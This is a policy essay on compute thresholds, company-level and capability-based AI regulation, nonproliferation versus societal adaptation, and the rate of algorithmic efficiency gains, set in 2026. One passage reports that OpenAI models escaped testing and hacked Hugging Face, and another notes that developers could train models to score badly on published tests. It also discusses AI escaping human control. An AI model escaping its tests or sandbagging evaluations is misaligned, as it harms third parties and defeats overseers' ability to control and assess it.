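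A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of these models, but it also has opponents. Anthropic used that figure in a draft bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure came a few days later. Most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, so it is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His worry about smaller companies doesn't depend on that gap, though, because cheaper chips will let more of them train at that scale.

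Ball's point about incentives also depends on what a law requires. Filing a report costs little compared with a training run costing many millions of dollars, so few developers would weaken a model to avoid filing one. But if crossing the threshold could delay a release by months, a developer just below it would have a strong reason to stay there. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that some observers already fear a "regulatory cliff" of this kind.

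### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The rules can apply to everything a covered company does, including how it guards its methods against theft and screens its staff.

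Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the way American law treats banks and drugs. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little once it is on the market. A bank's products change constantly, and bad management can quickly make a safe bank dangerous, so much of the regulation applies to the bank as a whole. They think AI developers are more like banks.

Applying the rules to companies based on their spending has a clear advantage for cheap models. OpenAI's spending would bring Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol under the rules however little compute they took to train. The law would also not need to define what counts as a new model, which matters because developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report periodically on any dangerous abilities it had found.

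The rules could also cover accidents during development. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's law did not apply to the incident. OpenAI had opposed that law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

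A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think this would work for long, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous. A company that copies a leading model, or adapts an open-weight one, may spend far less than $1 billion. A second set of rules might cover a few such companies, but they admit they have no very good answer if there are many. Limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still regulate the largest developers, whose models would pose dangers of their own.

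Lawmakers can combine a compute trigger with a company-level trigger, and the rules will cover different models depending on whether they require both or either. Most of California's requirements apply only if a company has more than $500 million in annual revenue and the model took more than 10^26 operations to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Requiring both keeps the burden on small companies low, but it exempts a large company's cheap models as well as a small company's large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another hybrid, in which training a single model above the compute threshold brings all of a developer's activities under the rules. That would cover the developer's cheaper models too, but it would still miss a company that makes only small models.

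### Rules for measured ability

A law could also apply to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing, much as the companies' own tiers do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal AI standards body to define covered models this way and keep the definition current. Such a rule would cover both Luna and an equally capable model from an unknown startup.

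Somebody would have to run those tests, and the most informative ones are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a "threat simulation", in which novices work through a harmless version of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with 153 novices. A small developer can't do this for every release. It could run automated tests for much less, and most small models would probably score too low on them to need further testing.

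Even good tests can't begin until a model is at least partly trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law takes effect when a developer finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. A law could avoid this by requiring a standard set of tests, but it would then need some other criterion for who has to take them.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI companies justify releases partly by showing limits on what a model can do, and a test can't show those limits once models score near the top. OpenAI gave its precautionary biology ratings for a related reason. If a law applied to any model that passed a test,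 such uncertainty would bring in many models that are probably harmless.

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text, is a measure somewhere between compute and tested ability. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. More efficient pretraining can lower loss without using more operations, so a loss limit would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and it couldn't have distinguished GPT-4o from o3. Lorica notes that developers held to such a limit would have reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and could look for better training methods while they waited to pass it.

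### Thresholds that move

If each year's methods need less compute for the same ability, a law could lower its threshold to match. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. A threshold that starts at T and stays at the same level of ability must then be

T / g^n

after n years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts g at several-fold, possibly ten or more. The table uses 3 and 10, alongside a threshold that rises fourfold a year, which is about how fast Heim and Koessler found training compute to be growing.

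| Years from start | Rising fourfold a year | Falling threefold a year | Falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After two years, the rising threshold is about 140 times higher than the slower of the two falling ones. A rising threshold applies only to the newest and largest models, which suits a regulator who wants to find new dangers, while a falling one tracks a known danger as it reaches smaller models. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, and say that better evidence that large models are safe would justify raising it.

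A falling threshold soon becomes burdensome. As it drops and chips get cheaper, it covers developers with less and less money, until it loses the advantage of sparing them. Lawmakers also have to forecast accurately how fast it should fall. If they lower it threefold each year when it should fall tenfold, it will be about 11 times too high after two years. Epoch AI's policy essay adds that regular updates could account for better pretraining, but that developers keep adding new kinds of training whose effect on ability nobody can yet predict from the compute.

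A law can let officials adjust the compute threshold instead of setting a fixed schedule. The European Commission has that power, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers their law covers but settled for yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly analysis.

van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, suggests judging each model against the best ones at the time, so that lawmakers needn't keep revising a number. This has an awkward result for cheap models. GPT-6 Astra was the best model OpenAI sold in September 2026. A model that matches it two years later may be far behind the leaders, and outside the rules, while being just as good at breaking into the same unpatched systems. She also stresses that modest algorithms can do great harm without any dangerous ability in the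 sense used here. The Dutch tax agency's simple fraud-detection system wrongly pursued many families. No compute threshold would have caught it, but other laws are better suited to harms of that kind.

### What a filter for first appearance secures

Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this by saying that a filter for new dangers doesn't need to catch later copies. Once testers find an ability in a large model, everyone knows that it exists and that smaller models will probably gain it later.

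This has some value because the expensive testing happens once, at a company that can afford it, and testers can compare later models with the result, as OpenAI did with Luna and GPT-5.4. An early warning also gives defenders time to use the strongest models, as Mozilla did when it fixed the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

The warning's value depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI's first Critical flagship was followed by a much cheaper Critical model from the company within 75 days. That is long enough to repair a browser, but probably not the ageing software of a hospital or a water company. The cheaper model still ran on OpenAI's servers, with monitoring. The warning matters most if the next model with the same ability comes from a developer with weaker safeguards, or has weights that anyone can download.

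The filter does nothing about that next model. If it was trained with less compute than the threshold, its developer has no duty under the threshold to test it, report it or secure its weights. The first model would be under close scrutiny and probably well guarded. Someone planning an attack would choose the model that is easiest to misuse, regardless of which had the ability first.

Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a partial remedy. According to Transformer, they also covered models with abilities similar to those of a model at the compute threshold. The essay called such a clause "a bit of a fudge". A regulator could make it more precise by waiting until a large model reaches a dangerous level, then publishing a short list of automated tests on which that model did well. Any later model with similar scores would need full testing,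 whatever its compute. Small developers would have to run only the short list unless their model did well on it. Developers could train a model to do badly on a published list, so some of the tests would have to stay secret. If a developer released the weights before anyone ran the tests, a high score would come too late to withdraw them.

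## Whether to hold back the spread of capabilities or prepare for it

A compute threshold can give warning of a dangerous new capability, but it does little about the cheaper models that later acquire it. Governments and developers can try to delay those models, an approach called nonproliferation after the term for nuclear weapons. Or they can accept that the capability will spread and reduce the harm it does, for example by repairing software, screening orders for dangerous materials and planning for recovery. Most writers want some of each, but they disagree about how long controls can work and what is worth giving up for them.

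### The case for holding back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them for good. In late July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that open-weight models are hard to guard or monitor and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. The signatories of an open letter defending open weights, organised by Microsoft (2026), also concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

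A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If it waits a year, it can use that year's evidence about the risks to decide whether to publish. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even if harm is unlikely, as long as the harm would be severe enough.

Deaths from an epidemic are permanent too. Amodei grants that open models also help defenders, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he thinks biology strongly favours attackers, because a capable enough model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case.

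Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about software in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Even if defenders can eventually harden all critical systems, they expect a period when AI can attack those systems but has not yet hardened them. They also think advanced AI is overwhelmingly likely to produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. If they are right, warning people about dangerous capabilities without also delaying them would be of little use.

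### Controls on chips, weights and research

Amodei's proposals are fairly moderate. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) lists chip export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His case for chip controls doesn't depend on open weights, because he argues in Anthropic's statement that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

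Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The signatories of Microsoft's letter prefer to address distillation with targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions, according to the copy published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

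In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a fuller programme to keep terrorists and other malicious users away from dangerous models indefinitely. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, summarises it as three measures: tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards into the models.

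MIRI's draft agreement goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover training runs of a size that is already ordinary. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

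The chip limit reinforces the compute limit, because a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to perform the prohibited amount of computation. If each chip does a plausible 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would complete about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, a fifth of that amount.

But those limits would not last long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, the same 16 chips running for a year would achieve what takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations today. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

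Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. They give two further reasons. One is that a single invention can bring years of progress with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The other is that a different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start. To enforce the restriction, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on a group they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands of people.

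Scher and colleagues call such restrictions normally a bad idea and admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They accept the downsides because they mainly fear a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control both who runs it and who trains the next one. The same applies to a model that can do much of AI research by itself, since it could find the efficiency gains that the agreement is meant to prevent. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, so the agreement would already be harder to enforce than when Scher and colleagues drafted it.

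### The case for preparing

Toner starts from the same falling costs but draws the opposite conclusion about misuse. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A "frontier target" is whatever the best models can do at the time, and governments can track it by watching the few companies that train on the largest scale. A "fixed-capability target" is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. That ability may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. A terrorist needs only that ability, even if the best models can by then do much more.

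She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a bomb takes less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the same escalation. They argue that because rivals can match leading models within months, a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and then public access to hosted ones, probably through licences. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and call the strategy brittle because it relies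 on one chokepoint. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on the controls and neglected its other defences would suffer more damage.

They all accept that the danger is real. Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She thinks developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers by getting better at forecasting, so that defenders start earlier.

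How much a longer buffer helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix half of the remaining exposed systems every h months. After a buffer of B months, the share still exposed is

2^(−B/h)

The table uses invented repair speeds. The shortest buffer, 2.5 months, is about as long as the 75 days between OpenAI's first Critical flagship and its much cheaper Critical model.

| Length of buffer | Half fixed each month | Half fixed every 6 months | Half fixed every 2 years |
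|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 18% exposed | 75% exposed | 93% exposed |
| 6 months | 2% | 50% | 84% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% | 25% | 71% |
| 24 months | Almost none | 6% | 50% |

Extending the buffer from six months to twelve helps the defenders in the middle column most. The fast ones have nearly finished by six months, and the slow ones are still mostly exposed at twelve. Only a delay of several years or much faster repair would make a large difference for the slow ones. If defenders don't use the extra time, a delay only postpones the harm.

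Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what using the time involves. They follow a harm through a chain of steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone misuses it, the misuse succeeds, and damage follows. Refusal training and access controls act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call everything later "adaptation" and divide it by where it acts:

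- Avoidance makes the misuse harder or riskier to attempt. A company can hide its staff's contact details from people who would send them fraudulent emails, and a state can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot such emails or by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. A power company can keep spare equipment and a plan for rapid repair.

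They recommend adaptation alongside controls on models, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, has also argued for restriction. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, he and Hazell expect limits on access to some AI capabilities to become increasingly necessary. The two positions are compatible if restriction delays the spread of capabilities and society uses that time to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the goal resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict computers. Software makers paid people who reported flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested programs automatically. Some of those testing tools have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and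 that for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. The executive can restrict AI companies with one decision, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and utilities, which the American government is bad at organising. This criticism of the government also points to a weakness in their own proposal. A government that cannot organise repairs may still be able to impose a delay, though the delay will achieve less without them.

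### Who reaches an ability first

Both sides can draw on a simple model of falling costs in Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, f_h(i), and the quality of its methods determines how well the resulting model performs:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

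Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach higher performance too (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

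Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost then falls fourfold a year. A company with $10 million can train it after about 20 months, and a group with $100,000 can after about five years. If the leading developer still spends $100 million five years on, it gets a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The small group now has the dangerous ability even though the leader's advantage hasn't shrunk.

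People who favour restriction can point out that new dangers appear first at a few rich companies, so governments know whom to watch. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of those companies to address the worst risks "at least for a time". But they warn that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get its capabilities immediately, because they no longer have to pay for training.

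People who favour preparation rely more on the access effect, which no rule for leading developers can stop. The performance effect also supports their case, because defenders can use the leader's newer model against attackers who have an older one, and the leader can run many more copies. Toner thinks this defence will work in some cases but shouldn't be the whole plan.

The model leaves out several factors that change the size of the lead. Leaders have kept raising their spending and keep their best methods secret, which widens the lead. The lead narrows when a task has a performance ceiling, where a better AI model no longer does the job any better. Near that ceiling, the defenders' newer AI model may be hardly better than the attackers' older one, and the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

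### Whether defenders need the models too

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions weaken defenders rather than attackers. In its letter, Microsoft argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late. Nvidia added that defenders must be able to inspect advanced AI, adapt it and run it on their own machines (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). A hospital under attack may not want to send its network data to an outside provider, whose filters might also block analysis of the attack.

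*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so he expects them to gain less from it. They are also unlikely to rely on hosted models, where monitoring can catch them, because they can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind and train away its refusals. Limits on hosted models therefore mostly restrict defenders. Saxe favours making strong hosted models widely available with monitoring, and releasing open weights more readily.

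Saxe's argument is strongest against limits on hosted models. It is weaker as a case for releasing new weights, because attackers who already have today's open models might still benefit from better ones. Many groups in this debate also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has faced accusations that it wants to protect that business.

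### What happened when the abilities began to spread

Much of the disagreement is about whether controls can keep an ability scarce for long, whether defenders use that time, and who gains more once everyone has the ability. Events since April 2026 bear on all three questions, beginning with Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, saw a hopeful precedent in that decision. If developers share dangerous capabilities with defenders first, defenders can use the roughly six-month lag of open models to prepare, although someone has to decide who counts as a defender. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting access failed within weeks, because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models. But the firms got those results after Anthropic had announced what Mythos could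 find, and it is easier to look for something once others have shown that it exists.

The evidence suggests that defenders did not make good use of the time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* found that Mythos and its successors had made it possible to find more flaws, and find them faster, but had not sped up repairs. This supports the case for preparing to the extent that extra money would do the most good in repair. It also suggests that a few months' delay achieves little by itself, and that stronger models don't automatically make defenders safer.

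It is still unclear who gains more. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) re-examines his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the Mythos weights had leaked in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he judged equally capable, had been out for over a month with little visible harm. That was before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. He still largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software.

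October was not a clear win for either side. Defenders disclose flaws to fix them, so a surge in disclosures may mean that defence is working, but attackers can also use each disclosure to target systems that nobody has updated. Lambert also describes an attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, so the model supplied only part of what the crime would require.

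Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat towards the other side. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they want urgent action to restore it.

### Software and biology

In cybersecurity, defenders can often use the same tools as attackers. A model that finds a flaw can also help write and test the repair, and a software maker can then send it to millions of machines within weeks. Getting it onto old or neglected systems takes longer. Most damage is recoverable if the victim has backups, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people.

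Biological defence is slower at almost every step. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturing and distribution took longer still. Makers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but an attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, but both take years, and a better model may not speed them up much. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

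But biology has obstacles that software lacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can monitor materials and equipment however AI develops. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no significant help in a real laboratory, suggests that practical skill remains a serious barrier. This favours preparation, because screening and tracking work against every attacker, including those who don't use AI.

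Someone can consistently support wide access to models for cybersecurity and strict limits on biological abilities, because they think defenders can repair software quickly once they have the tools, but that a biological defence may come too late and a mistake would be far deadlier. The reverse position is also consistent. Someone who thinks laboratory skill will stop most would-be bioterrorists may worry more about hacking, which AI agents can carry out from start to finish by themselves.

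Either combination is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same weights carry both kinds of ability. A provider that hosts its model can loosen its filters for security work and keep them tight for biology. A developer that publishes weights has to remove the biological knowledge beforehand, either by leaving it out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses it. Bernardi and colleagues describe unlearning as harder to undo than ordinary refusals, but warn that it could hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

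Limits on biological abilities would need some trigger other than compute, because specialised models can take little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 operations, according to Pilz and colleagues, who expect similar tools could play a crucial role in the development of biological weapons. Even MIRI's agreement would begin to monitor training only at 100 times that amount.

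## How fast the training compute for a given capability falls

Researchers' central estimates are that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about two to nine each year. A law that lowers its compute threshold annually has to keep pace with that decline.

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and the compute it needs then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs C / g^t operations to reproduce it. That number drops below a threshold T after

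t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. If the ability first took 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^25, then C/T is 10. At g = 3 the ability drops below the threshold after 2.30 / 1.10 years, or about 2.1. At g = 6 it takes 2.30 / 1.79 years, or about 1.3. An ability that first took 10^27 operations would stay above the threshold for twice as long.

To keep covering models with the same capability, lawmakers would have to halve the compute threshold every seven or eight months at g = 3 and every four or five months at g = 6.

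This trend can explain only a small part of the price drop between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in 2026. In the 75 days between the two models, the training compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by about 20% at g = 3 and 31% at g = 6, while Sol's price was 80% below Astra's. Price is a poor guide to training compute, however, because a model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train.

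### Estimates from past models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much compute each year's methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

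This works only for abilities that the older methods could reach. If no affordable model from 2012 could do a task, the measured gain is enormous but means little. Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency at a particular ability may often improve faster before anyone has observed the ability than afterwards. The formula above counts from the ability's first appearance, so it may need the slower, later rate.

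The standard estimate in 2024 was that the training compute needed for a given level of language model performance fell roughly threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of past language models and found that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

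*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead. Models soon score near the top of any single benchmark, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to get a longer record. It assumes that each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty can be described by a single number, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve as the difference between the two changes. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

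They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. If b rises by Δb, ln(F) can fall by Δb/k with no loss of capability, so g = e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

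The sixfold figure depends heavily on those Llama models. The estimate is fivefold using only the first generation, fourfold using only the second and twentyfold using only the third, and the full uncertainty range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models that made the best use of their compute, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, which may be a better guide to cheap models. They also excluded distilled models from the data, so a distilled model may reach a given capability with even less training compute of its own than they estimated.

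The newer estimate is higher probably in part because benchmark scores include the effects of training after pretraining, which loss misses, as it did with GPT-4o and o3. Similarly, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score either. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

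### Why the rate depends on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same share of compute at every size of training run, though they said they lacked the data to test this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* made the same assumption, after finding that gains that vary with scale seemed to matter very little.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate savings would suggest 21.7-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements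 it had not tested, the team could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

Larger training runs benefited more. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text added a 3.7-fold gain. In all, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

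They extrapolate across several powers of ten and warn that small errors in the measured trend could change the multipliers. They did not test better training data, which might add a good deal to the gains, and their study ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. So 2.1 is probably too low for 2026, but the dependence on scale could still hold.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, with no yearly gain.

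| Estimate | g | Time for an ability to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Where a 10^26 threshold must be after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 1.0 years | 1.2 × 10^24 |
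| Ho and colleagues, upper end of the main range | 50 | 0.6 years | 4 × 10^22 |

If gains depend on scale, g is not a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the methods:

capability = min(A, F) × F

Better methods help here only if the training run is large enough to benefit from them. In arbitrary units, a capability of 100 takes 100 units of compute when A, the quality of the methods, is 1, and 10 units when A is 10. Further improvements in methods cannot reduce the requirement below 10 units.

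Real methods are unlikely to hit such a hard floor. But the compute needed for an ability could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations fairly quickly, because runs of both sizes are large enough to use the same methods, and then take much longer to reach 10^23. Assuming a constant g would therefore exaggerate how soon a small group could train a dangerous model from scratch. However, the same paper suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up. A strict threshold would give them a reason to look for methods that work in smaller runs.

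Developers' own figures may also measure something different from what a regulator needs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In his invented example, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about threefold. At the 2025 model's scale of 10^25 operations, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. A regulator tracking last year's ability needs the 2.5-fold figure or a slightly lower one, because the new methods would match the old model with less than 10^25 operations.

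### The speed-up in pretraining

These estimates all come from models released before 2026, and pretraining seems to have improved faster since. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these losses for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

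This doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better methods or better data, and the loss figures alone can't separate these. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, combining a delayed increase in compute with two years of accumulated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. Such a catch-up would happen only once.

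Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he mentions the worry. OpenAI admits, however, that its sample of code is small. Techkoll reports that, according to METR's update, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

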